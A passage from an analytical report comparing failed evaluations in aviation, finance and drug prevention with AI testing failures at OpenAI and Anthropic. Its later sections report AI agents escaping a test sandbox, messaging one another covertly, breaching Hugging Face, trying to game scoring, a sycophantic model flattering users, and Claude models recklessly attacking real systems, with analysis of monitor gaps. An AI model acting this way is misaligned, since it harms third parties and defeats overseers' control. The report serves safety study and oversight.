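Organizational routine also contributed. If a procedure calls for a new assessment only when a change affects one phase of flight, engineers can follow it correctly without ever checking whether the old assessment still holds. AI developers could make the same mistake by retesting a model only when its weights change, as Google at first appeared to do with Deep Think.

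Superstitious learning fits the MAX less well than the Nimrod. The MAX had carried passengers for only 17 months before the first crash, so it had no long record of its own that could create false confidence, although earlier 737s had one. A scientific limit fits badly because Boeing could have used the second sensor from the start.

It is less clear which kind of decoupling occurred. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, and the committee replied that two crashes of "a compliant airplane" proved the regulations inadequate. Compliance with inadequate regulations would be a gap between means and ends. But if relying on one sensor broke an FAA requirement, as the committee's fact sheet states, there was also a gap between policy and practice. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and their party affiliation might have affected how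 harshly they judged a Republican administration's regulator. However, Indonesia's accident investigators also criticized the reliance on one sensor and the assumptions about pilots.

### The stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American home loans from lenders or guarantee them against default. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to design a stress test. Under the test, each company had to hold enough capital to survive 10 years of severe losses, plus an extra 30% to cover other risks.

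*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructed how the test worked for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO used a statistical model to estimate how likely a loan was to default from factors such as its age, its size relative to the home's value, and the chance that the borrower now owed more than the home was worth. Every quarter, the regulator ran the companies' current loans through the model, assuming that house prices would follow the path they had taken in a group of southern states from 1984 to 1993. It then added up the losses to calculate how much capital each company needed.

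OFHEO spent almost a decade developing the test, which took effect in 2002. Experts called it "state of the art", and three prominent economists concluded that if the companies could meet the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". In all 24 quarters that the rule was in force, both companies reported enough capital to meet it. In September 2008, the government declared them insolvent and took control of them. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

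The main flaw was that OFHEO never re-estimated the model. OFHEO had based it on loans made between 1979 and 1997, but the mortgage market changed. In the data from before 2000, borrowers who had put down less than 10% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had put down more than 40%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely to default. In 2008, the model predicted that about 5 in every 1,000 loans would default within two years, but about 25 did.

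Frame and colleagues tested whether better upkeep would have helped by re-estimating the model every quarter with the data available at the time. They also tried adding other information, including credit scores, local unemployment and county-level house prices. They then ran each version through OFHEO's stress scenario. By law, the companies had to hold at least 45 cents of capital per $100 of guaranteed loans, so an estimated loss above that amount would have shown the minimum was too low.

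| Version of the model | First estimated loss | Loss exceeds the legal minimum | Estimated loss per $100 of loans at the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Start of 2008 | Third quarter of 2008 | $0.51 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | First quarter of 2007 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | $1.70 |
| Re-estimated, with added information | End of 2006 | Near the end of 2007 | About $3.70 |

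The original model produced its warning in the quarter when the companies collapsed. Simply re-estimating it would have given the regulator three more quarters to act and roughly halved its errors in forecasting defaults after 2006.

Two of OFHEO's assumptions also made the test too easy. Its scenario had house prices rising for the first 10 quarters, when new loans are at growing risk of default, and then falling 11% from their peak. In the actual crisis they fell almost 18%. Frame and colleagues think it is fair to criticize the initial rise. They don't think it is fair to criticize the scenario simply because its fall was too small, because hardly anyone expected prices to fall as far as they did and a test severe enough to rule out every failure might cost more than it is worth.

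The test also ignored the companies' future loans. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. In 2002, Congress's auditors had advised against adding future loans because the necessary assumptions would be "inherently speculative". This was a real difficulty, but leaving the loans out amounted to assuming they would do no damage.

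The test could hardly have changed a decision at Freddie Mac anyway. Throughout 2003–2007, it implied a capital requirement below 2%, while a separate rule already required between 3% and 4.5%. The test therefore failed both conditions for an effective evaluation, because it was insensitive to the growing danger and a stricter rule made its result irrelevant.

Changes in lending standards were well documented, so people at OFHEO had reason to doubt that a model based on old loans still worked. Frame and colleagues analysed loan data and did not interview staff, so their calculations cannot show who raised such doubts. The model's forecasts were consistently too low, but the errors were fairly small from 2002 to 2006 and grew dramatically only when the housing market turned, so they gave little warning.

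A transparency requirement probably helped keep the test unchanged. The law required OFHEO to disclose the model in full, and the regulator published every scenario and estimate in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Frame and colleagues suggest that this made any significant change administratively cumbersome. OFHEO could still amend the rule, and it published technical amendments in December 2006.

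Organizational routine fits this case best. OFHEO ran the same model quarter after quarter because that was the default, and updating it took special effort. A competency trap fits badly, since OFHEO could have re-estimated its own model with methods it already knew. A scientific limit may explain why the model left out future loans, but not why OFHEO kept the old estimates. The companies' interests may also have contributed, because a low capital requirement suited both of them, but Frame and colleagues' calculations cannot show whether either company resisted an update.

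The test ended when the government took over the companies and suspended their capital requirements. The Federal Reserve had no ready-made model for testing banks at that point, but it made stress tests a regular part of bank supervision from 2010. In *US stress tests of Fannie, Freddie 'spectacular failure,' Fed finds* (2015), Roland reports that the New York Fed's research director saw lessons for those tests in the earlier failure.

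The case also complicates the argument for making AI developers publish their tests in detail. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes, and it allowed Frame and colleagues to reconstruct this one. But if every improvement needs a long formal process, a developer may leave a test unchanged as models change. California's SB 53 avoids most of this problem because it requires large developers only to justify changes to their frameworks.

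### The D.A.R.E. drug-prevention program

In D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education), police officers visit schools to teach children to resist peer pressure and avoid drugs. The Los Angeles police started it in 1983. The lessons came from another program, Project Smart, according to Youth Today's *A DAREing Rescue* (2001). One of Project Smart's developers said that D.A.R.E. had taken a version his team had already overhauled "because it wasn't working". But a 1986 study reported positive results, and the US Justice Department gave D.A.R.E. $140,000 to expand nationwide.

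Later studies were much less favourable. *The Complicated Relationship between Research and Practice* (Berman and Fox, 2009) counts more than 30 evaluations that found a negligible long-term effect on teenage drug use. In a well-known 1998 study, the criminologist Dennis Rosenbaum followed 1,798 students. The program's benefits, such as better knowledge of drugs and more confidence in refusing them, wore off within one or two years. Among suburban students, drug use was 3 to 5 percentage points higher with D.A.R.E. than without it. Yet around 2009, about 75% of American school districts still used the program.

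The education researcher Carol Weiss at first assumed that local officials did not know about the evidence. Her team tested this in Birkeland, Murphy-Graham and Weiss (2005), *Good reasons for ignoring good evaluation*. As Berman and Fox describe the study, the researchers chose 16 school districts in four states where large evaluations of D.A.R.E. had already taken place. Half of the districts were using the program in 2001. Few officials had read the research itself, but almost all had seen or read something about it. Some showed the interviewers newspaper articles they had cut out.

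Officials who kept D.A.R.E. gave three main reasons. Some had never expected it to reduce drug use by itself, and one school board member called that expectation "silly". Others valued the relationships it built between police officers, students and schools. For example, D.A.R.E. officers at a Colorado high school helped reassure students that it was safe to return after the shootings at nearby Columbine. Many believed their own district's version was better than the ones researchers had studied.

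Building relationships was a good reason to keep the program if officials valued that enough to pay for it. Their belief that the local version was better was more doubtful. Some versions must have been better than average, but officials had little evidence that theirs was one of them. Weiss described the officials' reasoning as a mixture of "rationality and rationalization".

D.A.R.E.'s national organization had its own interest in survival. Rosenbaum, who later reviewed the dispute in *Just Say No to D.A.R.E.* (2007), accused it of using lawyers to sue or threaten critics. A regional director acknowledged that the organization's head had openly disdained most of the researchers. Lobbying influenced some districts, but Berman and Fox do not think it explains why three-quarters of the districts kept the program. They may be somewhat generous to D.A.R.E., because the branch of the Justice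 Department that funded them had also paid for the program's expansion.

The research eventually had consequences. Six of the 16 districts had dropped D.A.R.E. in the few years before the interviews, and negative findings played a part each time. In one Illinois district, the health coordinator saw a critical magazine article that her husband had saved for her. In a Massachusetts town, a local campaigner used the findings to persuade the governing board to end the program despite the school superintendent's objections. In 1998, a congressional subcommittee called on D.A.R.E. to revise its lessons.

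The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, then committed $14 million over five years to improve D.A.R.E. It chose D.A.R.E. over a new program because D.A.R.E. already had a national network and an excellent system for training police officers. A team at the University of Akron replaced lectures with discussions and added lessons for older students. Early results in 2002 showed small improvements in students' attitudes and refusal skills. But Hurricane Katrina disrupted the study, and many students in the comparison group received other drug education. Rosenbaum and other critics rejected these problems as excuses for inconclusive results. D.A.R.E. adopted a different curriculum, called keepin' it REAL, in 2009.

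The best explanation is that officials judged D.A.R.E. by different goals from the ones researchers measured. Similarly, a developer may keep an old question set to compare models. Both choices can be sensible, but a school that keeps D.A.R.E. to improve relations with the police still needs another way to prevent drug use.

Neither ignorance of the evidence nor simple superstitious learning explains this case well, because officials had independent studies to correct the impressions they got from their own schools. A competency trap might explain part of the foundation's decision, since D.A.R.E.'s trained officers and national network made any new program look slow and expensive. But the foundation used those officers and that network to try new lessons, which is nearly the opposite of being trapped.

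### Limits of the comparison

The Nimrod, the 737 MAX and the stress test are famous because they ended in disaster. Like the cases Barkett and colleagues chose, they therefore cannot show how often a weak assessment leads to harm. Haddon-Cave's findings suggest that it usually doesn't. He found the same faults in military safety cases generally, including excessive length, audits that checked only the process, and little input from crews. Most of the aircraft and equipment those safety cases covered did not suffer a similar catastrophe.

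Hindsight may also make the people involved in a disaster look more careless than they seemed at the time. Weiss's team interviewed officials who did not have to answer for anyone's death, and heard mostly thoughtful reasons for keeping a program that had failed at its official goal. The Nimrod team might have given similarly reasonable explanations if someone had interviewed them in 2004. Records from the time can partly correct for hindsight, and some are still damning, such as the list of hazards that BAE left open.

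The D.A.R.E. case does not have this hindsight problem, but D.A.R.E. is a program rather than a test. Researchers could measure its effects by comparing participants with other students, while AI developers rarely have comparable evidence about a safety evaluation. D.A.R.E. is therefore good evidence that an organization may keep a practice after others have shown that it does not work, but weaker evidence about what happens when nobody has measured whether a practice works.

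The cases also differ in how often the evaluation was repeated. The Nimrod's safety case was a single project that lasted almost four years, and the 737 MAX assessment was part of certifying one aircraft. Only the stress test was run repeatedly by the same organization in nearly the same form, as AI developers' question sets are. It ran for six years before the crisis exposed its flaws, whereas METR rebuilt its time-horizon test within a year of publishing the original.

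## Three episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three failures in their testing, one from 2025 and two from 2026. Unlike most system cards, these accounts describe who saw a warning and what the company did next. But the companies wrote most of the record, and outside reviewers have checked only parts of it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

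On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, saw the problem by 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its review.

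The review used question sets to measure skills such as math and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also talked to the model to see whether it felt right. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious use and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and tracked measures such as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

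None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not made this research part of its release process. It did test for hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress, so a bad score would not necessarily have stopped the update.

Results from the question sets and the user trial looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt "slightly off", although they did not name sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite their unease because the users in the trial liked the model. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

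The users' approval was a poor guide because OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which the company believes helped make the model too agreeable. OpenAI then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating, and a model trained to win approval will tend to score well on it.

Such a trial can be misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of updates are sycophantic, and that users like 90% of those and 70% of the others. A good trial then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 12.5%. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of the others, their unease alone raises it from 10% to 25%. Both results together raise it to 30%, provided they are independent. A company in this position should worry slightly more after a good trial, but OpenAI took its trial as a reason to dismiss the testers' doubts.

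The review rested on the assumptions that harm mostly comes from malicious users and that people like what is good for them, so it had no way to score a model that harmed people by pleasing them. The testers felt some unease, but OpenAI had no rule for how much unease should stop a launch. This was probative blindness, since the company was reassured by scores that provided little evidence about the problem.

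A scientific limit does not explain the gap well, because OpenAI already had related research and was adding sycophancy tests to its release process within a week of withdrawing the update. Routine is a better explanation. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year and expected this one to be fairly subtle, so staff had little reason to rethink the checks. Commercial interest is harder to rule out, because a model that users like is also good for business.

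OpenAI promised several changes on 2 May 2025.

| Promise | What would show that OpenAI kept it |
|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | Scores in later system cards |
| Let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even without exact measurements | A launch delayed for such a reason |
| Give more weight to hands-on testing | A case in which testers' doubts outweighed good scores |
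| Improve the question sets and user trials | Results from models with deliberately planted sycophancy |
| Better measure whether models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for their behavior | Published results for successive models |
| Sometimes let volunteers try a model before release | An announced trial |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Release notes |

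OpenAI's statement came a week after the failure, too early to show which promises it kept. Outsiders can check the release notes fairly easily. The promise to block launches matters most and is the hardest to verify, because companies rarely announce that a tester's doubts delayed a model. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but only after a much more serious failure.

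### OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sealed environment, communicated with one another without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI published its account on 26 August in the 37-page *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

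| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The warning did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
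| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service | They rebuilt the service and closed the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | No new finding | They resumed the cybersecurity evaluations |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a breach without naming a culprit | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Another alert led investigators to OpenAI's own agents | OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and made a public statement |

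The agents carried out the main part of the breach between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI did not know about it for roughly a week (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The late-May sighting came during training runs, before the July evaluations, which may help to explain why nobody connected the two.

Some staff knew about the message board in May and June, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not. According to WIRED, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, later wrote that "we weren't aware" of the agents' hidden messages at the time. It is still unclear why employees had not passed on what they knew. When WIRED asked, a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

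The July repair dealt with the damaged service but not with the models' behavior. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed. The responders had handled the outage as a security incident, which naturally led to the question of how to close the hole. They also needed to ask whether the same models would look for another. OpenAI has since acknowledged that agents' behavior does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents.

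OpenAI assumed that the test environment would contain the models. Staff had tested the environment, which made them more confident in it than they should have been. They had also turned off the safeguards that protect OpenAI's products so that the evaluation would measure everything the models could do. That is a good reason to turn off a filter that blocks dangerous actions, but it does not explain why nobody was watching, because software that only reads a record of the run would not have lowered the score.

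OpenAI already had such software. Its chain-of-thought monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and they covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. The technical report attributes this to an earlier focus on coding, but WIRED found it unclear why the gap had remained. The computing power needed may have contributed, since OpenAI says it now uses significantly more of it for monitoring.

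The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible but probably too optimistic, because staff made the monitors better at detecting this behavior after studying the incident. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitors' designers had never seen.

ExploitGym also had weaknesses as a measurement. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. An impossible task can't measure a model's ability, because every model fails it. Deleting all the unsolved tasks would be a mistake, though, because some may just be very hard, and a test needs hard tasks to avoid saturation. OpenAI's version also did not check whether a model had found its answer in the intended way, so a model could have scored well by cheating.

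Structural secrecy explains this episode better than the normalization of deviance does, because the division of work kept the warning from people who could have used it. Staff saw several departures from the rules and work went on each time, which resembles the normalization of deviance. But only six weeks passed between the first sighting and the restart in July, and the people in charge could not have become used to earlier signs they had not seen. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that a launch date influenced the advice on 27 June.

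The episode also reopened the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had exempted from certain safeguards because the model had not demonstrated that it could work autonomously for long periods. Fortune (2026) noted in July that the models in the Hugging Face incident had reportedly worked on their own for days, which seems to meet the condition for those safeguards.

### The 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when staff needed a reason to stop a run.

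Responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have stopped the run on 27 June if OpenAI had classed that alert among the most severe. But the on-call staff did not think it serious enough to stop the run, and they might have rated it low under the new system too. OpenAI was still working out its severity levels in August.

Pauses are also expensive. If one severe alert in 50 is real and each pause costs $200,000, a company spends about $10 million on pauses for every real incident it catches. That may be well worth paying, but it gives managers a reason to narrow the definition of "severe" and tired responders a reason to call an alert false. Similarly, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives.

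Other changes at OpenAI depend less on a quick judgment. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. It is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and it is building a system to end evaluations if responders don't answer. It also paused some training. As of 26 August, its largest planned run was still on hold and its review of how staff had handled the early warnings was unfinished.

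### What METR was allowed to examine

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI emphasized that the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR concluded that they mostly wanted to find out how the test would score them. OpenAI's shorter post describes this motive as an additional factor. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little about agents that are trying to fool the scoring.

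METR's investigation reveals much less about OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. The company's own investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR could therefore confirm much of what the agents did, but not why staff let the run continue.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's text. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It also admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some judgment calls during drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions.

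### Anthropic's search of past evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. It notified the affected organizations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organizations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

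Anthropic had relied on the test environment to keep the models offline. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the environment, had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither had checked carefully enough to notice. Anthropic then repeated the mistake in its instructions, telling the models that they had no access. Anthropic's case involved a missing barrier, whereas OpenAI staff had tested a barrier and trusted the result too much.

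The company had already spent months strengthening its security. In the spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and temporarily stopped developing most new product features. But "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic observed that an exercise with only fictional targets can seem low-risk because nothing inside it is real.

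The records of the runs contained the evidence, but Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of them afterwards. It has not published the size of that sample. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad ones, and a 10% sample would have missed all six more than half the time. Sampling works well for common faults, but a developer that wants to catch a very rare one has to check nearly everything.

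Anthropic had been running cybersecurity evaluations since February 2025, and by July 2026 it had gone 17 months without a known incident. Incidents had occurred, but nobody had found them. Anyone reassured by the record would have misjudged the outcome itself, as Zollo's bankers may have done. Anthropic does not report whether its staff drew confidence from the record.

The first search was itself incomplete. Anthropic used AI agents to find the runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and the search covered only those runs. In August, staff assembling records for METR found another set of runs with internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, bringing the total to seven runs.

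Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Finding all four is some evidence that the method works, but a method that catches only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of doing so, and the search could have missed others. The staff who designed it also already knew what the four incidents looked like, which makes finding them a weaker test.

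### A revised diagnosis

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been working from a false description of their environment, and their reasoning suggested they believed it. The newest model stopped once it realized its target was real, which Anthropic took as a reason for "cautious optimism".

By 31 August Anthropic had added two alignment problems to its explanation, and on 9 September it set out the evidence. One was what it called biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. The other was recklessness, in which a model continues a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic acknowledged that its first account had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

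Researchers had tested the first diagnosis by rerunning the models from various points in the records, sometimes with altered evidence. In the incident that worried them most, stronger evidence that the systems were real made little difference until it was unambiguous. Anthropic had drawn a hopeful lesson from a single run in which the newest model stopped, but that may have been luck, because the model carried on in most of the reruns.

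The first diagnosis suited Anthropic, since customers would probably worry less about a misconfigured test than about a reckless model. But Anthropic revised it six weeks later, which an organization that cared only about its image would have had little reason to do. Anthropic says it had hurried to disclose the incidents quickly. Quick disclosure helped other developers, and the later correction limited the harm from the mistake.

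Anthropic's alignment tests had not revealed misbehavior this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has now built one. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The new test can therefore distinguish between models that the earlier tests did not. But the models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was a simulation, so the results may not predict what they would do in a real system.

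Anthropic also checked whether its new monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Anthropic says the monitors that block actions during a run catch this behavior reliably. Another kind, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most worrying incident. This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's estimate too, because its monitors also rely on what a model writes down.

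### New rules for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents, and briefly paused its internal ones. Both have since resumed. It asked every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow these practices:

- Run the test in a hardened environment, normally without internet access, and verify this before every evaluation.
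- Check the environment for weaknesses first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that each task is solvable in principle.
- Tell the model what it may and may not do, instead of only describing its surroundings.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end any run that goes beyond its limits.

Each practice requires a person to check or state something that Anthropic or its partner had assumed. The main danger is that the checks become another routine. A tester could look at a setting before every run to check that the internet is switched off, without noticing that the setting is wrong. Trying to reach an outside address would be a better check.

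All four incidents involved Irregular's environments, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes them as a problem in the supply of evaluations rather than four independent model failures. This correctly explains how the models got online, but not what they did next. Anthropic's reruns suggest that a properly informed model might still have gone ahead. The incidents also involved only one supplier, so they are weak evidence about how often other suppliers make the same mistake.

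### Gaps in the public record

Developers have reasons to be careful about what they admit. WIRED reported that by late August, attorneys general from 15 states had asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its shorter post from the same day says they "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault.

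Other incidents may remain undisclosed. Fortune (2026) reported in September on a separate case involving OpenAI's agents and a hijacked German wiki. The European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. Two members of Congress had earlier asked OpenAI whether it knew of cases like the Hugging Face breach, and one said the company had refused to answer.

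*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) uses theories from criminology and safety science to examine 18 incidents, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. One of these theories, that warnings can accumulate unrecognized before a disaster, fits OpenAI's experience between May and July. The paper recommends better escalation of warnings and comparable safeguards for internal and public uses of a model. It cautions that its cases cannot show what causes such incidents or how common they are, because they include only misbehavior that someone observed and disclosed. A developer that never searches its records would therefore look safer than Anthropic, because it would have less misbehavior to disclose.

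METR's next investigation should be able to examine more of the organizational side. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and covers records from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with the investigators. METR wants such access to become normal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving major developers' agents and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These researchers would be able to run the models and analyze their training data.

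## When organizations change a failing routine

OpenAI and Anthropic changed how they run cybersecurity tests only after their models broke into other organizations' systems. Research on other industries suggests that people rework a routine most readily when it is new or has just visibly failed, and least readily when they are busy. Governments can also impose changes, with mixed results.

### The first few months

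In *Windows of Opportunity*, Tyre and Orlikowski (1994) studied how three manufacturing and service organizations adapted to new technologies. People explored a technology and fixed its problems in a burst soon after it arrived. Once they settled into using it, any unsolved problems became part of how the organization worked. A companion article, *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, reports that this effort fell sharply after the first few months. Later changes came in occasional spurts, when something unexpected happened or users discovered a new possibility.

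The best time to question a safety evaluation may therefore be within the first few releases that use it. The person who wrote it probably still works there, and nobody yet relies on a long series of its scores. In the example of the 200 virus questions, the author knew that the 60% threshold was a guess. Reviewers could have recorded that in an afternoon after the second release.

A company can also deliberately open a new window for change, for instance by reviewing all its tests whenever it starts training a new generation of models. Tyre and Orlikowski studied only three organizations, so the window may not close as firmly everywhere. Feldman's university housing staff kept changing their routines year after year, but they could see when the results were disappointing.

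### Do organizations learn from failure?

Rocket launches are useful for studying failure because failed launches are hard to hide. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that organizations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones. They analyzed more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. After a year, organizations retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34% of what they had learned from a success. If the rate for failures stayed constant, an organization would lose half of what it learned from one in about six years.

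When the space shuttle *Atlantis* launched in 2002, a piece of foam insulation broke off and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA investigated very little. Foam broke off again during the launch of *Columbia* in January 2003, and the shuttle was lost with its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai advised organizations to analyze small failures and near misses instead of waiting for a disaster.

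The statistics behind such findings may be misleading, however. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, examined the usual method, which estimates how the chance of failure depends on an organization's past successes and past failures:

chance of failure = *a* + *b* × (past successes) + *c* × (past failures).

The method produces a negative *c* even if every outcome is random, yet researchers interpret a negative *c* as evidence that the organization learned from its failures. From the attempt after one failure up to the next failure, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes grows, and the only failure comes at the end. Failure therefore appears to become more likely as successes accumulate, which makes *b* positive. To fit the record as a whole, *c* then has to be negative. A second problem, in how the method calculates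 statistical significance, makes such false results look stronger than they are.

Bennett and Snyder demonstrated this with American liver transplants. They replaced the real outcomes with random ones, which ruled out any learning, and the usual method still found that hospitals learned strongly from deaths. This false effect was about twice as large as the effect the method found in the real data. They then analyzed more than 111,000 transplants using a method without these flaws. After a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same center was slightly more likely to die too, whereas learning would have made that death less likely.

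The transplant centers may still have learned something. The new method covered at most 10 past operations, or about three months on average, so it could have missed a reform that took a year. Bennett and Snyder also did not claim to have refuted every earlier study, because the details of the methods vary. But they list Madsen and Desai's study among those using a similar method, so its numbers need caution. The committee that gave Bennett and Snyder a journal's best paper award in 2026 judged that studies based on interviews and observation are more informative on this question unless the large statistical studies fix the problem (Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026)).

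Bennett and Snyder quote the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asks executives how many of their organization's failures deserve blame. The executives usually say 2% to 5%, but admit that the organization treats 70% to 90% as blameworthy. As a result, many failures go unreported. The launch industry's record is less impressive than one would expect if every failure taught a great deal. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 5% of orbital launches still fail and that the rate has not improved significantly in 50 years. New companies and new rockets keep entering the industry, though, so individual organizations could be learning even if the overall rate hardly changes.

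Whether organizations learn from failure seems to depend on the kind of failure. In *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, Schulze, Barlow and Angus accept that organizations can learn from rare failures with clear causes, but are unsure whether they learn from common failures that are hard to explain. Garzón‐Vico, Rosier and colleagues (2019) report in *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* that companies developing drugs learned more from success than from failure.

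OpenAI's sycophantic update was an easier failure to learn from because users noticed the behavior within days and the company could identify a likely cause in the model's training. If a question set wrongly passes a model that has dangerous biological knowledge, the error may never lead to a visible failure, so waiting to learn from failure is a poor plan for that kind of test.

### Learning, then forgetting

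An organization may also forget a lesson it has learned. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) builds a theory from the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents and tests it on pharmaceutical companies that introduced drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. Of 146 companies, 48 had a serious error, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). Such an error could force a company to withdraw a drug or add a prominent warning to its label.

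After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, ran more drug tests and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. Haunschild and her colleagues interpret this as a shift of attention from innovation to safety. Attention then drifted back to innovation until another error restarted the cycle. Polidoro said that no data point in the sample showed a company doing equally well at innovation and safety.

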